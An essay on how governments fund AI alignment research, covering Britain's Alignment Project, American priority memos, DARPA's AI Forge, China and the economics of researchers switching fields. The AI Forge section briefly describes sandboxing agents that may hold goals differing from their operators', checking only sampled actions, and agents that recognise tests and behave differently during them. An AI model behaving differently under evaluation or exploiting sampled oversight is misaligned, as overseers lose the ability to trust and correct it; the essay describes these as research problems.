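The White House sends American agencies a list of priorities to use when they draft their budgets. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Russell Vought, who runs its budget office, wrote the latest list, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026). It asks agencies to consider the priorities "as appropriate". An agency that skips a subject breaks no rule, although Vought's office reviews its budget request and can press for changes. Congress then decides how much money the agency gets.

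The lists also take a long time to have any effect. The July 2026 memo is for the 2028 financial year, which starts in October 2027, so a professor could easily wait 18 months for a grant that resulted from it. The memo set one firm deadline. Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit plans for changing how they award grants and support researchers. Kratsios and Vought left budget priorities out of those plans, so the deadline did not apply to research subjects.

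Earmarked funding restricts an agency more, so if few good researchers apply, the agency has to fund weak projects or leave money unspent. An institute lasts longer than a round of grants because it has staff and a continuing budget, but ministers can change its purpose. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name that year. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the application website for an American research programme.

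Talent measures fund or admit people and leave the choice of project more open. A studentship funds a doctoral student for several years. When a new degree is officially recognised, universities can enrol students in the subject and have a reason to hire teachers. A visa lets a foreign researcher take a job, but an employer still has to offer the job.

The wording of a designation matters as much as its form. Most large economies have named AI a priority, and nearly all the resulting money goes to making AI more capable or putting it to use. Money for "AI safety" may go to alignment, self-driving cars or protecting children online. "AI security" often means defence against hackers. A government can also fund alignment research without calling it "alignment", as the United States has begun to do.

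### Britain funds alignment by name

The British government has the clearest alignment programme. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners later added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million total, and Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. The institute hasn't said how much came from British taxpayers, so the total is not a measure of British public spending on alignment.

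Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60. At most 7.5% of applications won a grant, a much lower success rate than at America's National Science Foundation (NSF).

The institute's call for proposals invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. Its guide for applicants, *Our priority research areas*, sorted the open questions by academic discipline, so an economist could turn to the economics section without first learning how alignment researchers divide up their field. All the questions came under two aims: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

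Some of the grants did go to prominent academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and they are applying the mathematics from that work to AI systems. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with a human employee, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour.

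Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but researchers can't predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test whether it works on larger models and whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

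Other grants went to people already in the field. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both communicating in ordinary language people can read. LawZero exists to do this kind of work and would probably have continued without the grant, perhaps more slowly. The institute hasn't published how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment, the figure that would best show whether the programme expanded the field.

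The average grant was about £450,000. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, including overheads and computing, £27 million pays for 180 years of work. That would fund 90 full-time researchers for two years, or between 4% and 9% of the estimated workforce under the middle definition of alignment research. The workforce would grow by less than that, because some of those researchers would have done similar work anyway.

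The institute has not held a second round. It first announced that applications would reopen in summer 2026, but now says on the project's website, without giving a reason there, that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. The departure of senior alignment staff to found Resolution may have contributed, since a round needs experts to advise applicants and judge proposals.

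The institute has two smaller grant programmes. AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund is worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, which is enough for 25 to 100 projects. Alignment is one of its four subjects, along with control, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Applicants must propose research that wouldn't happen without the money, but reviewers have to rely largely on what applicants tell them to judge this. The other programme has funded 20 projects on how society can cope with AI failures in areas such as finance and energy, which is mostly safety work other than alignment.

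The institute has also recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them test models for dangerous capabilities or study misuse, so the number who do alignment research is lower. Since 2019 Britain has also funded a centre at King's College London and Imperial College London that trains doctoral students in "safe and trusted" AI. The centre concentrates on AI built from explicit rules and models of the world, and only some of its research concerns the goals of systems like ChatGPT.

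### What American priority lists have named

American officials have changed their wording several times in three years.

| Date | Document | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Budget priorities for 2025 | "Trustworthy" AI, including safety and security |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| September 2025 | Budget priorities for 2027 | Interpretability, controllability, steerability and robustness |
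| July 2026 | Budget priorities for 2028 | AI for scientific discovery |

The Biden administration put trustworthy AI at the top of its R&D priorities for fiscal year 2025, according to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023). It asked agencies to request funding for work on several threats from AI, including harm to democracy and privacy and lost economic opportunity. Alignment would have fitted under safety, along with many other kinds of work.

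NSF had already opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme that year, with $20 million from its own budget and from the charity now called Coefficient Giving. The programme paid university teams to study whether systems built with machine learning stay safe when conditions change. The first awards came to about $10.9 million. The programme shows that an ordinary science agency can fund research close to alignment, with help from a private funder.

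The Trump administration dropped most of the language about trust but kept some of the technical subjects. In September 2025, Vought and Kratsios (2025) asked agencies to emphasise "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*. They also listed resistance to attack and better methods of evaluation. A controllable system is one that people can correct or stop, and a steerable one follows their directions. These subjects cover much of alignment research, so this is the closest an American priority list has come to naming it.

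Kratsios and Vought left all of these subjects out of the July 2026 list. They still wanted agencies to fund foundational computer science and mathematics, but their AI priorities were scientific models, data, automated laboratories and computing power. Agencies could not spend money in line with the earlier list until the 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026, after the White House had issued the new one.

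Agencies can still fund a subject that isn't on the list. They could justify alignment theory as foundational mathematics, or as work that industry is unlikely to do, which Kratsios and Vought want agencies to favour. But Kratsios and Vought also praised the government's main AI programme for avoiding parts of AI research that already attract plenty of private capital. Officials who looked at the labs' alignment teams, or the billion dollars that Coefficient Giving may commit this year, could decide that alignment is one of those parts. They would be overlooking the theoretical work that has little commercial value and employs only a few dozen people.

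The July 2026 memo could help alignment researchers indirectly. It accompanied a science strategy, *Science: A New Golden Age*, in which Kratsios (2026) recommended putting "the individual scientist over legacy institutions". Kratsios argued that government funding relies too much on a narrow set of established institutions, that researchers spend nearly half their time on administration, and that some grants take almost two years from application to award.

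The memo turns these complaints into advice for agencies:

- pay more fellowships directly to students, who could choose their university, supervisor and topic and keep the money if they moved
- offer more grants of five years or longer, with all the money set aside at the start
- create small "fast grants" that need only a few pages of writing and give an answer within a month

A portable fellowship could pay for a doctorate in alignment, and a fast grant could pay for a professor's first experiment in the field. But neither favours alignment, and a student in quantum physics would be equally eligible for the money.

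### AI Forge

The Action Plan's passage on interpretability, control and robustness was a small part of a long document. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a plan that also covers deregulation, chip manufacturing, data centres, government purchasing and free speech. But the passage did name the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research funder, to lead the work, with help from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

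The AI Forge programme pays university teams for short projects and gives them access to large models and computing power. According to DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), the armed forces need AI that behaves predictably in life-or-death situations, but companies have little commercial reason to do the research. DARPA drew up the research questions after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

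Much of the research is alignment research under another name. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which most researchers would call alignment. The guide covers both poorly chosen training measures and cases where a model learns the wrong goal from a good measure, as in the coin example. DARPA also wants models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person for guidance.

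Another AI Forge project could design a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what an AI agent can do. DARPA tells applicants to assume that the agent may have learned goals that differ from the operator's. Checking every action would slow the agent down, so one suggestion is to require approval in advance only for high-stakes actions and check a sample of the others afterwards. DARPA also wants tests whose results still apply in real use, because capable agents can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

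Some of the programme lies outside alignment, such as tracking where software components came from, protecting classified data and checking scientific results produced by AI. The military purpose also influences which questions get attention. Even so, an interpretability specialist could apply with a project that would suit the Alignment Project just as well.

The budget appears modest. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, each paying $750,000 to $3 million, or sometimes more, for a project of up to a year. Five awards a year would cost $3.75 million to $15 million. If each researcher cost $200,000, that would fund 19 to 75 people for a year. Seventy-five people would be a useful addition to the field, but one-year projects are poorly suited to funding a doctorate or a permanent post.

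Applying is more complicated than for an ordinary grant. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong (a forum popular with alignment researchers), asked for early statements of interest. Each university could send only one, approved by its vice president for research or someone of similar rank, so a lone alignment researcher would have had to persuade colleagues and administrators to include the subject. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which suggests that many universities were interested, though answering a request for information takes much less effort than writing a full proposal.

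According to GovSignals, the next stages involve a pitch day, a choice by the programme's governing council and a subcontract negotiated through Riverside Research, a non-profit. DARPA plans to revise the research questions every six months. The second set adds assurance, the study of when people can keep trusting a system as conditions change, and also covers how to control AI that does research and development by itself. Frequent revision makes sense when models change so quickly, but a professor who spends a year preparing to enter the field may find that the questions have changed.

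The British and American efforts both date from July 2025. Britain announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. As of autumn 2026, AI Forge had posted a second set of research questions on its website and promised to publish the next schedule on 23 October, but had listed no awards there. Britain already had a specialist institute to run its programme and partners to fund it, while the American agencies first had to agree on the questions and then set up a new way to choose projects.

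### Where most of the American money went

The government's main AI research programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and in July 2026 the federal government announced commitments of more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The designation is for AI as a scientific tool, so using a model to find new battery materials clearly qualifies, while studying whether that model might deceive its users has a much weaker claim to be included.

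The programme shows how quickly researchers can respond to a designation that comes with funding. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that officials chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of less than 6%. That is slightly lower than the Alignment Project's rate, though the programme received more than six times as many applications.

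Much of the $5 billion comes out of existing budgets. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reports that Kratsios told a congressional committee that agencies such as NSF and NASA would supply the money, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Committee members also asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Making one part of AI a national priority can reduce funding for another. If NSF moves money to AI for science while its total budget shrinks, it will have less for other computing research, which could include alignment.

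The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists some of the individual amounts. The Department of Energy promised over $250 million for research awards, and the Department of Defense expected to commit more than $1.5 billion in total. Companies and other partners pledged over $800 million more, some of which may be in services. Google's $40 million contribution consists of cloud credits and AI use.

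NSF also made smaller investments under the Action Plan. It lists $100 million for five AI research institutes and a centre to coordinate them, and $75 million for open AI models for scientists, to which the chip company NVIDIA added $77 million. The institutes work on subjects from materials discovery to education, and some of their staff may study how AI behaves. Each of NSF's two investments is several times the $15 million that five AI Forge projects would cost at $3 million each.

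In early October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead of the rest of the world in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the announcement followed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The order did not change what anyone in the field works on.

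At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Neither task funds academic research. The report could still lead to a research programme if it recommends one and names an agency to run it, as the Action Plan did.

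### China

AI has been a national priority in China since at least 2017, and Chinese leaders have repeatedly mentioned its safety. That year the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, which also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to establish a system for supervising AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

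The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the same phrase can refer to a model with the wrong goals, a data leak or a chatbot that discusses forbidden political subjects. The Party's 2024 decision also concerned supervision more than research, so an official could faithfully carry it out by setting up a licensing system for chatbots, even if no professor switched research fields.

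China has no single institute like Britain's. In February 2025 several organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Its members already had their own staff and budgets, so founding it didn't create a large new group of researchers.

Even so, public money almost certainly pays for most Chinese alignment research. Most of the key research groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab has government backing. The money comes mainly through salaries, laboratories and general research grants, so the share spent on alignment is hard to determine.

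The leaders' statements may have contributed to the rise in Chinese safety papers since 2024, because Chinese universities pay close attention to official priorities. But the number of safety papers at international conferences also rose steeply as researchers everywhere gained access to better language models, so the Chinese increase could have happened without any change in official wording.

### Canada, Australia and Singapore

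Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, are partners in the Alignment Project, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined them in the second group of funders. A smaller country can pay for alignment research this way without recruiting its own reviewers, who are scarce. But its academics have to compete with applicants from other countries, so the money may build up the field abroad.

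Singapore has concentrated on getting researchers to agree on what work is needed. In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute published *International Scientific Priorities for Building a Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem*, which has sections on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, defining what a system is for, verifying that it works as specified, and controlling highly capable systems. A funding agency could use these sections to outline a call for proposals, but until one does, following the document is voluntary.

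Joint statements by governments have had less to do with alignment. The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies adopted nine declarations at their 2026 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Apart from child safety, their discussions of AI focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

### The measures compared

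The last column gives posts where a government has created them, and otherwise the projects it has funded.

| Country | Instrument | Wording | Money | Posts or projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Alignment Project | Alignment | £27 million, partly private | 60 projects |
| Britain | Challenge Fund | Alignment, control, safeguards, resilience | £5 million | Room for 25–100 projects |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | AI security, with alignment as one subject | Continuing public budget | Over 100 technical staff recruited, on all subjects |
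| United States | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | Safety | $20 million, partly private | University projects |
| United States | September 2025 priority list | Interpretability, controllability, steerability | None attached | None |
| United States | AI Forge | Interpretability, control, robustness, assurance | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Several projects a year planned |
| United States | Genesis Mission | AI for science | Over $5 billion | 278 projects |
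| United States | Super Intelligence Force | American leadership in AI | No research money announced | No research posts announced |
| China | National plan and leaders' statements | Safe, reliable and controllable AI | Share for alignment unclear | Mostly existing university and institute posts |
| Canada | AI safety institute | AI safety | C$50 million over five years | Number working on alignment unclear |
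| Australia | Partner in the Alignment Project | Alignment | Part of the £27 million | Part of the 60 projects |
| Singapore | International list of research priorities | Trustworthy, reliable and secure AI, including control | None attached | None |

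## How a designation would reach academics and students

A designation adds researchers to alignment only if it changes what somebody decides to work on. Take a professor of computer vision who finds alignment interesting but has never published on it. Moving makes sense for this professor if

*F* + *S* + *J* + *I* > *C*

*F* is the gain in expected funding, which is the chance of winning a grant multiplied by its size. *S* is the gain in standing with colleagues, journals and hiring committees. *J* is the gain in job prospects for the professor and their students. *I* is the gain in interest, which includes the belief that the work matters. *C* is the switching cost, which is the time, output and reputation the professor loses by moving. Any of the gains can be negative. They can be added up by valuing each at the amount of money the professor would accept in its place. Nobody does this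 sum in practice, but it helps to separate the effects of different designations.

| Measure | Terms it changes most |
|---|---|
| Statement or priority list without money | *S*, and *F* if researchers expect money to follow |
| Earmarked grants | *F* |
| Dedicated institute | *J* |
| Studentships and academic posts | *J*, mostly for students and recent graduates |
| Computing power, expert advice and paid time to learn the subject | *C* |

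Earmarked grants can still leave *F* negative. America's National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, while Britain's Alignment Project funded at most 7.5%. If both offered the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, a proposal to the NSF would be worth £85,500 on average and one to the Alignment Project no more than £33,750. A professor who can apply to both is better off than before, even though alignment is still not the better-funded subject.

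Researchers also have less to lose by changing topics when prospects in their old one worsen. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examined American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then struggled to get funding as US-China relations deteriorated. Many changed topics, and those who stayed closest to their old work lost the most funding. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that machine learning researchers who kept to their old topics during the rise of deep learning received fewer citations, even compared with others who published on the same topic at the same conference in the same year. The popularity of topics explained only about a fifth of the difference. Adaptable researchers may write better papers, but the result suggests that changing topics is less of a sacrifice in a fast-changing field.

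Students have less to lose than professors, but switching disciplines has drawbacks for them too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a doctorate outside their original discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A computer scientist who takes up alignment usually stays in the same discipline, so the penalty should be smaller. Mathematicians and economists, whom the Alignment Project wants to attract, may face the full penalty unless they find a referee in the field.

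### Whether a label alone can raise status

A hiring committee may be more willing to create a post in AI alignment once the government has called the subject important, especially if the committee expects grants to follow. Students may learn that the subject exists, and find it easier to explain to a sceptical supervisor. A national prize would cost little, but it would mostly raise the standing of a few people who were probably well known already.

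Journals and conferences are harder to influence, because editors and reviewers in Britain and America don't take instructions from ministers, but influencing them may not be necessary. The main machine learning conferences accepted more than a thousand safety papers in 2025, so experimental alignment research is already respectable there. Theory probably has more to gain from a designation, since only about eight of those papers were on agent foundations or alignment theory.

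The best recent evidence that official words can change research comes from the response to news reports in early 2025 that American agencies were screening grants for discouraged terms such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected about 28,000 economics working papers from before and after the reports. Economists usually post these papers before peer review, so changes show up quickly. Papers from American universities that relied heavily on federal research money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use the flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment, compared with papers from other American universities.

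The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which points to self-censorship rather than cancelled grants. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment, and the rest from papers on other questions, where dropping the words may have changed little of the research. The overall effect is modest. It was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university.

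A list that praised alignment would probably have less effect than the flagged words, which came with executive orders and losses of funding. By January 2026, the NSF had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. It is also much easier to drop a subject than to learn one. An interpretability researcher could add a sentence about control to a grant proposal in five minutes, while a database researcher would need a year or more to write a good proposal on control. Researchers would therefore relabel their existing work first, and that might be most of what happened.

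A designation also has to last long enough for academics to plan around it. American officials put interpretability and controllability on their priority list in September 2025 and left them off the next one ten months later. An assistant professor with six years to earn tenure would be unwise to change subject for a priority that could be dropped that quickly. A designation without money could still persuade people who were already close to switching to alignment, but it is unlikely to persuade many others.

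### How AI-written papers change the signals

Universities are also becoming less sure how to judge researchers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now limits authors to five submissions and asks for a video in which an author explains each one. Its public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier editions.

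Some theory professors want hiring committees to change too. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), they propose that committees consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. This would make it easier to switch to alignment, because someone who spent a year learning the field and then wrote three good papers would no longer lose out to a rival who had written twelve.

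But committees that trust papers less may put more weight on references and personal connections. Safety employers already do this, which disadvantages people from departments with no alignment researchers. A programme that paired newcomers with established researchers could help in a way that an official label can't, by giving them a referee who knew their work.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's subject

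Most professors would want a grant before they moved into alignment research. The best-known estimate of how large it must be comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School. Myers studied calls for proposals at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier publications and recorded who applied. From this, he estimated how much extra money it took to make scientists willing to apply for work further from their own.

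Money mattered far less than the similarity of a scientist's work to the call. In the study, being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), an article for a general audience, estimates that getting a scientist to change their work by 30% would take roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a qualitatively small change at an extra $1 million a year.

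Moving into alignment probably takes less money than these figures suggest. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new samples and staff with different laboratory skills, while a machine learning researcher can use the same computers and much of the same code. More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, even though the fund was worth only about £34,000 per application. That doesn't show that switching is cheap for everyone, because many of the applicants may already have been working on something close to alignment, and applying didn't commit them to moving.

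Myers also measured the effect of winning by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. If alignment grants work the same way, a government that funds a single round should expect many of the professors to return to their earlier research topics.

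Studies in Europe found even weaker effects. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, examined targeted calls from a Swedish research foundation. Applicants moved towards the subject of a call more than similar scientists who hadn't applied, but applicants who won grants moved no further than those who didn't. Writing a proposal may have interested people enough to continue without the money, or applicants may have already been heading that way and the grants did little to change their direction. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these explanations.

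If a call for proposals itself attracts people to alignment, the Alignment Project may have influenced hundreds of teams it never funded. Otherwise, the fund may have paid people who were moving into the field anyway. The UK AI Security Institute could find out fairly cheaply by comparing what the 60 winners and the 41 unsuccessful finalists publish over the next few years.

*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, the Research on Research Institute's summary of its study of Norway and Switzerland, reports no clear evidence that targeted grants shift researchers' topics more than ordinary grants do. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the researchers' other publications changed little.

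That would disappoint a government that wanted professors to move completely, but the workforce could still grow. A professor who spends a fifth of their research time on alignment may use the grant to hire a postdoc and two students who spend all of theirs on it. Studies that follow only the lead researcher miss those three people.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether paying people to change subject produces good science. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that such shifts could lead to less influential work, and cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a subject is to fund the people already in it. Myers is more optimistic because targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, whose productivity may more than cover the additional cost. A government that wanted alignment research to grow would have to accept some less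 experienced teams, because the shortage of supervisors would soon limit how far established groups could expand.

### Grants designed for people who are switching

The terms of a grant affect which academics can risk moving into alignment. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. An untenured researcher with a five-year grant may still be dismissed in year three, so untenured researchers would probably also need a promise about their jobs, such as extra time before the tenure decision.

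Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. Funders almost always pay for results. A grant for switching to alignment might pay for a year of reduced teaching and a postdoc who already knows the field. It would cost far less than $4 million, but some recipients would return to their old subject after the year.

The Alignment Project goes some way towards this, because the AI Security Institute gives teams an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. But it normally pays monthly in arrears, once teams have reported on agreed milestones. A large university can easily advance the money, but a small group may struggle to. Milestones also suit people who already have a plan better than people who are still learning the subject.

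### How much of the money goes into higher pay

Research money can raise pay without adding researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the identity *E* = *N* × *w*, where *E* is spending on researchers, *N* is their number and *w* is their average wage. If *N* is fixed, every extra pound spent on researchers goes into wages.

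Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compared scientists' pay with changes in American government research spending between 1968 and 1994. From 1980 to 1984, when the military was expanding, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer reports that, by Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on physicists also grew by 11%, it bought only about 4.5% more of their work. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such increase. This makes it more likely that government spending caused the increases for physicists and aeronautical engineers.

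Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a programme expected to add 100 researchers' worth of work would add between 67 and 77. Employers without government money would also have to pay more to keep their staff.

This discount probably doesn't apply evenly to alignment. It matters mainly for senior alignment researchers, who are already scarce. Newcomers come from a much larger AI workforce, and a £27 million fund is far too small to affect pay there. A programme therefore gets more researchers for its money by spending most of it on newcomers and their supervision.

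### What £27 million buys

The Alignment Project, for example, has £27 million, only part of it from governments. At £120,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 225 years of work, or about 112 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for two years. If half of that work would have happened anyway, the fund adds about 56.

The cost per person depends mostly on who does the work. Median pay in American computing departments, scaled up from nine months to a full year, is roughly $89,000 for a postdoc and $36,000 for a doctoral research assistant. Pay for a team of one postdoc and two students would average about $54,000 per person. Doubling that to cover tuition, overheads and computing gives about £80,000 at $1.33 to the pound. Experienced staff cost much more, so the table also includes the £150,000 used earlier to estimate the fund's effect.

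| Cost of a researcher for a year | Years of work | FTEs for two years | FTEs added if half the work is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | 338 | 169 | 84 |
| £120,000 | 225 | 112 | 56 |
| £150,000 | 180 | 90 | 45 |

The 50% is a guess, and it matters more than the cost. Romer cites Scott Wallsten's finding that small firms seemed to use American research grants in place of other funds, with little or no net increase in spending. American tax authorities also rejected 20 to 30% of the spending that firms claimed under a research tax credit, which suggests that people apply a label too broadly when money depends on it. Academics have fewer other funds to replace, so additionality should be higher for them, but nobody has measured it for alignment grants.

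For a fund of this size, 56 FTEs would be a respectable result. They would increase the workforce under the middle definition by 2 to 6% for two years. After that, the postdocs and students would need other jobs or another grant.

### How long each route takes

Funding existing groups is the fastest route. The Alignment Project announced its first grants about seven months after it opened, though it had planned to decide within about four. Other routes take years. The estimates below assume a year to recruit someone, four years for a first degree and five for a doctorate.

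| Measure | When somebody starts work | When it yields a newly trained independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to an existing group | 6–12 months | Depends on whom the group hires |
| Doctoral studentship | About 1 year | About 6 years |
| New academic post | 1–2 years | About 7 years, when the first student graduates |
| New undergraduate degree | 5–6 years | 10 years or more |

Doctoral students count as alignment researchers long before they graduate, so studentships would increase the headcount within about a year. The studentships would take much longer to relieve the shortage of people who can supervise others.

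Studentships are useful only if someone can supervise the students. CSET estimated in 2021 that at least 900 tenured or tenure-track professors at American universities could supervise doctoral research in AI. If 5% of them moved into alignment and built groups of seven, they would create 315 places. That would transform academic alignment research, but it would take several years because the professors' existing students would need to finish their projects first.

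New academic posts in alignment could add supervisors without requiring existing academics to change subject. Between 2011 and 2020, enrolment in the computing departments that CSET studied tripled, from about 61,000 students to 182,000, while tenure-track staff grew by only 27%. Government funding for alignment posts would directly address this shortage of staff.

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science has since fallen, dropping by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%. Departments with fewer students have less tuition income and need fewer teaching assistants, so they may cut both new posts and doctoral places. If they do, government money would be more likely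 to create posts that universities wouldn't have paid for themselves.

Weak job prospects might also push some graduates towards a funded doctorate, because they would be giving up less to do it. The fall in graduate enrolment suggests that few have done so yet. Students may doubt that any computing degree will lead to a job. A studentship of four or five years doesn't remove that doubt by itself, but guaranteeing a research post afterwards might.

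Students also need to know how earlier graduates fared. When Romer's assistant began applications to 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering, none provided information about graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of the ten business schools he approached included it in the application pack. A government could require programmes to publish this information as a condition of its alignment studentships. Publishing it would attract applicants at almost no cost if graduates were doing well, and would stop the government from training people for jobs that don't exist if they weren't.

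Foreign students may respond faster than domestic ones. As American doctoral programmes in science and engineering expanded between 1986 and 1995, doctorates earned by foreigners doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while those earned by citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. A country that restricts alignment studentships to its own citizens, or makes visas hard to get, should therefore expect slower growth.

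### Why the same label does more in China

American universities choose their own professors, design their own degrees and decide how many doctoral students to admit. A federal priority list affects those decisions mainly through the grants that may follow. British universities also make these decisions themselves, although part of their funding depends on a government assessment of their research quality every few years. Panels of academics judge the research and don't give extra marks for work on a national priority.

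In China, one official decision can change several terms of the inequality at once. The Ministry of Education maintains the national catalogue of degree subjects, controls how many doctoral students universities may admit, and evaluates departments. University leaders answer to the Party as well as to their colleagues. If the ministry made alignment a recognised subject and gave it extra doctoral places, a university would have reason to hire professors in it even without a separate programme of alignment grants, and those professors would have students and a clearer path to promotion.

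The same pressure makes relabelling more attractive, because a department that needs to show progress on a priority can rename an existing course much faster than it can find someone to teach a new one. The Chinese term for AI safety is broad, which makes renaming easier.

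## What happened when governments gave priority to other fields

Five earlier cases show what can happen when a government gives priority to a research field: American science after Sputnik, American medical research around 2000, nanotechnology, the ethics of genome research, and AI in China. All five fields grew, but it is harder to tell how much of the growth governments caused. Governments tend to favour fields that researchers already find promising, and money, jobs and public excitement often increase in the same few years.

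### American science after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Congress responded the next year with the National Defense Education Act, which treated the supply of scientists as a matter of national security. The Act paid for student loans, better teaching of science, mathematics and languages, and fellowships for doctoral students. It also paid for testing and guidance to find able pupils and encourage them to continue their education.

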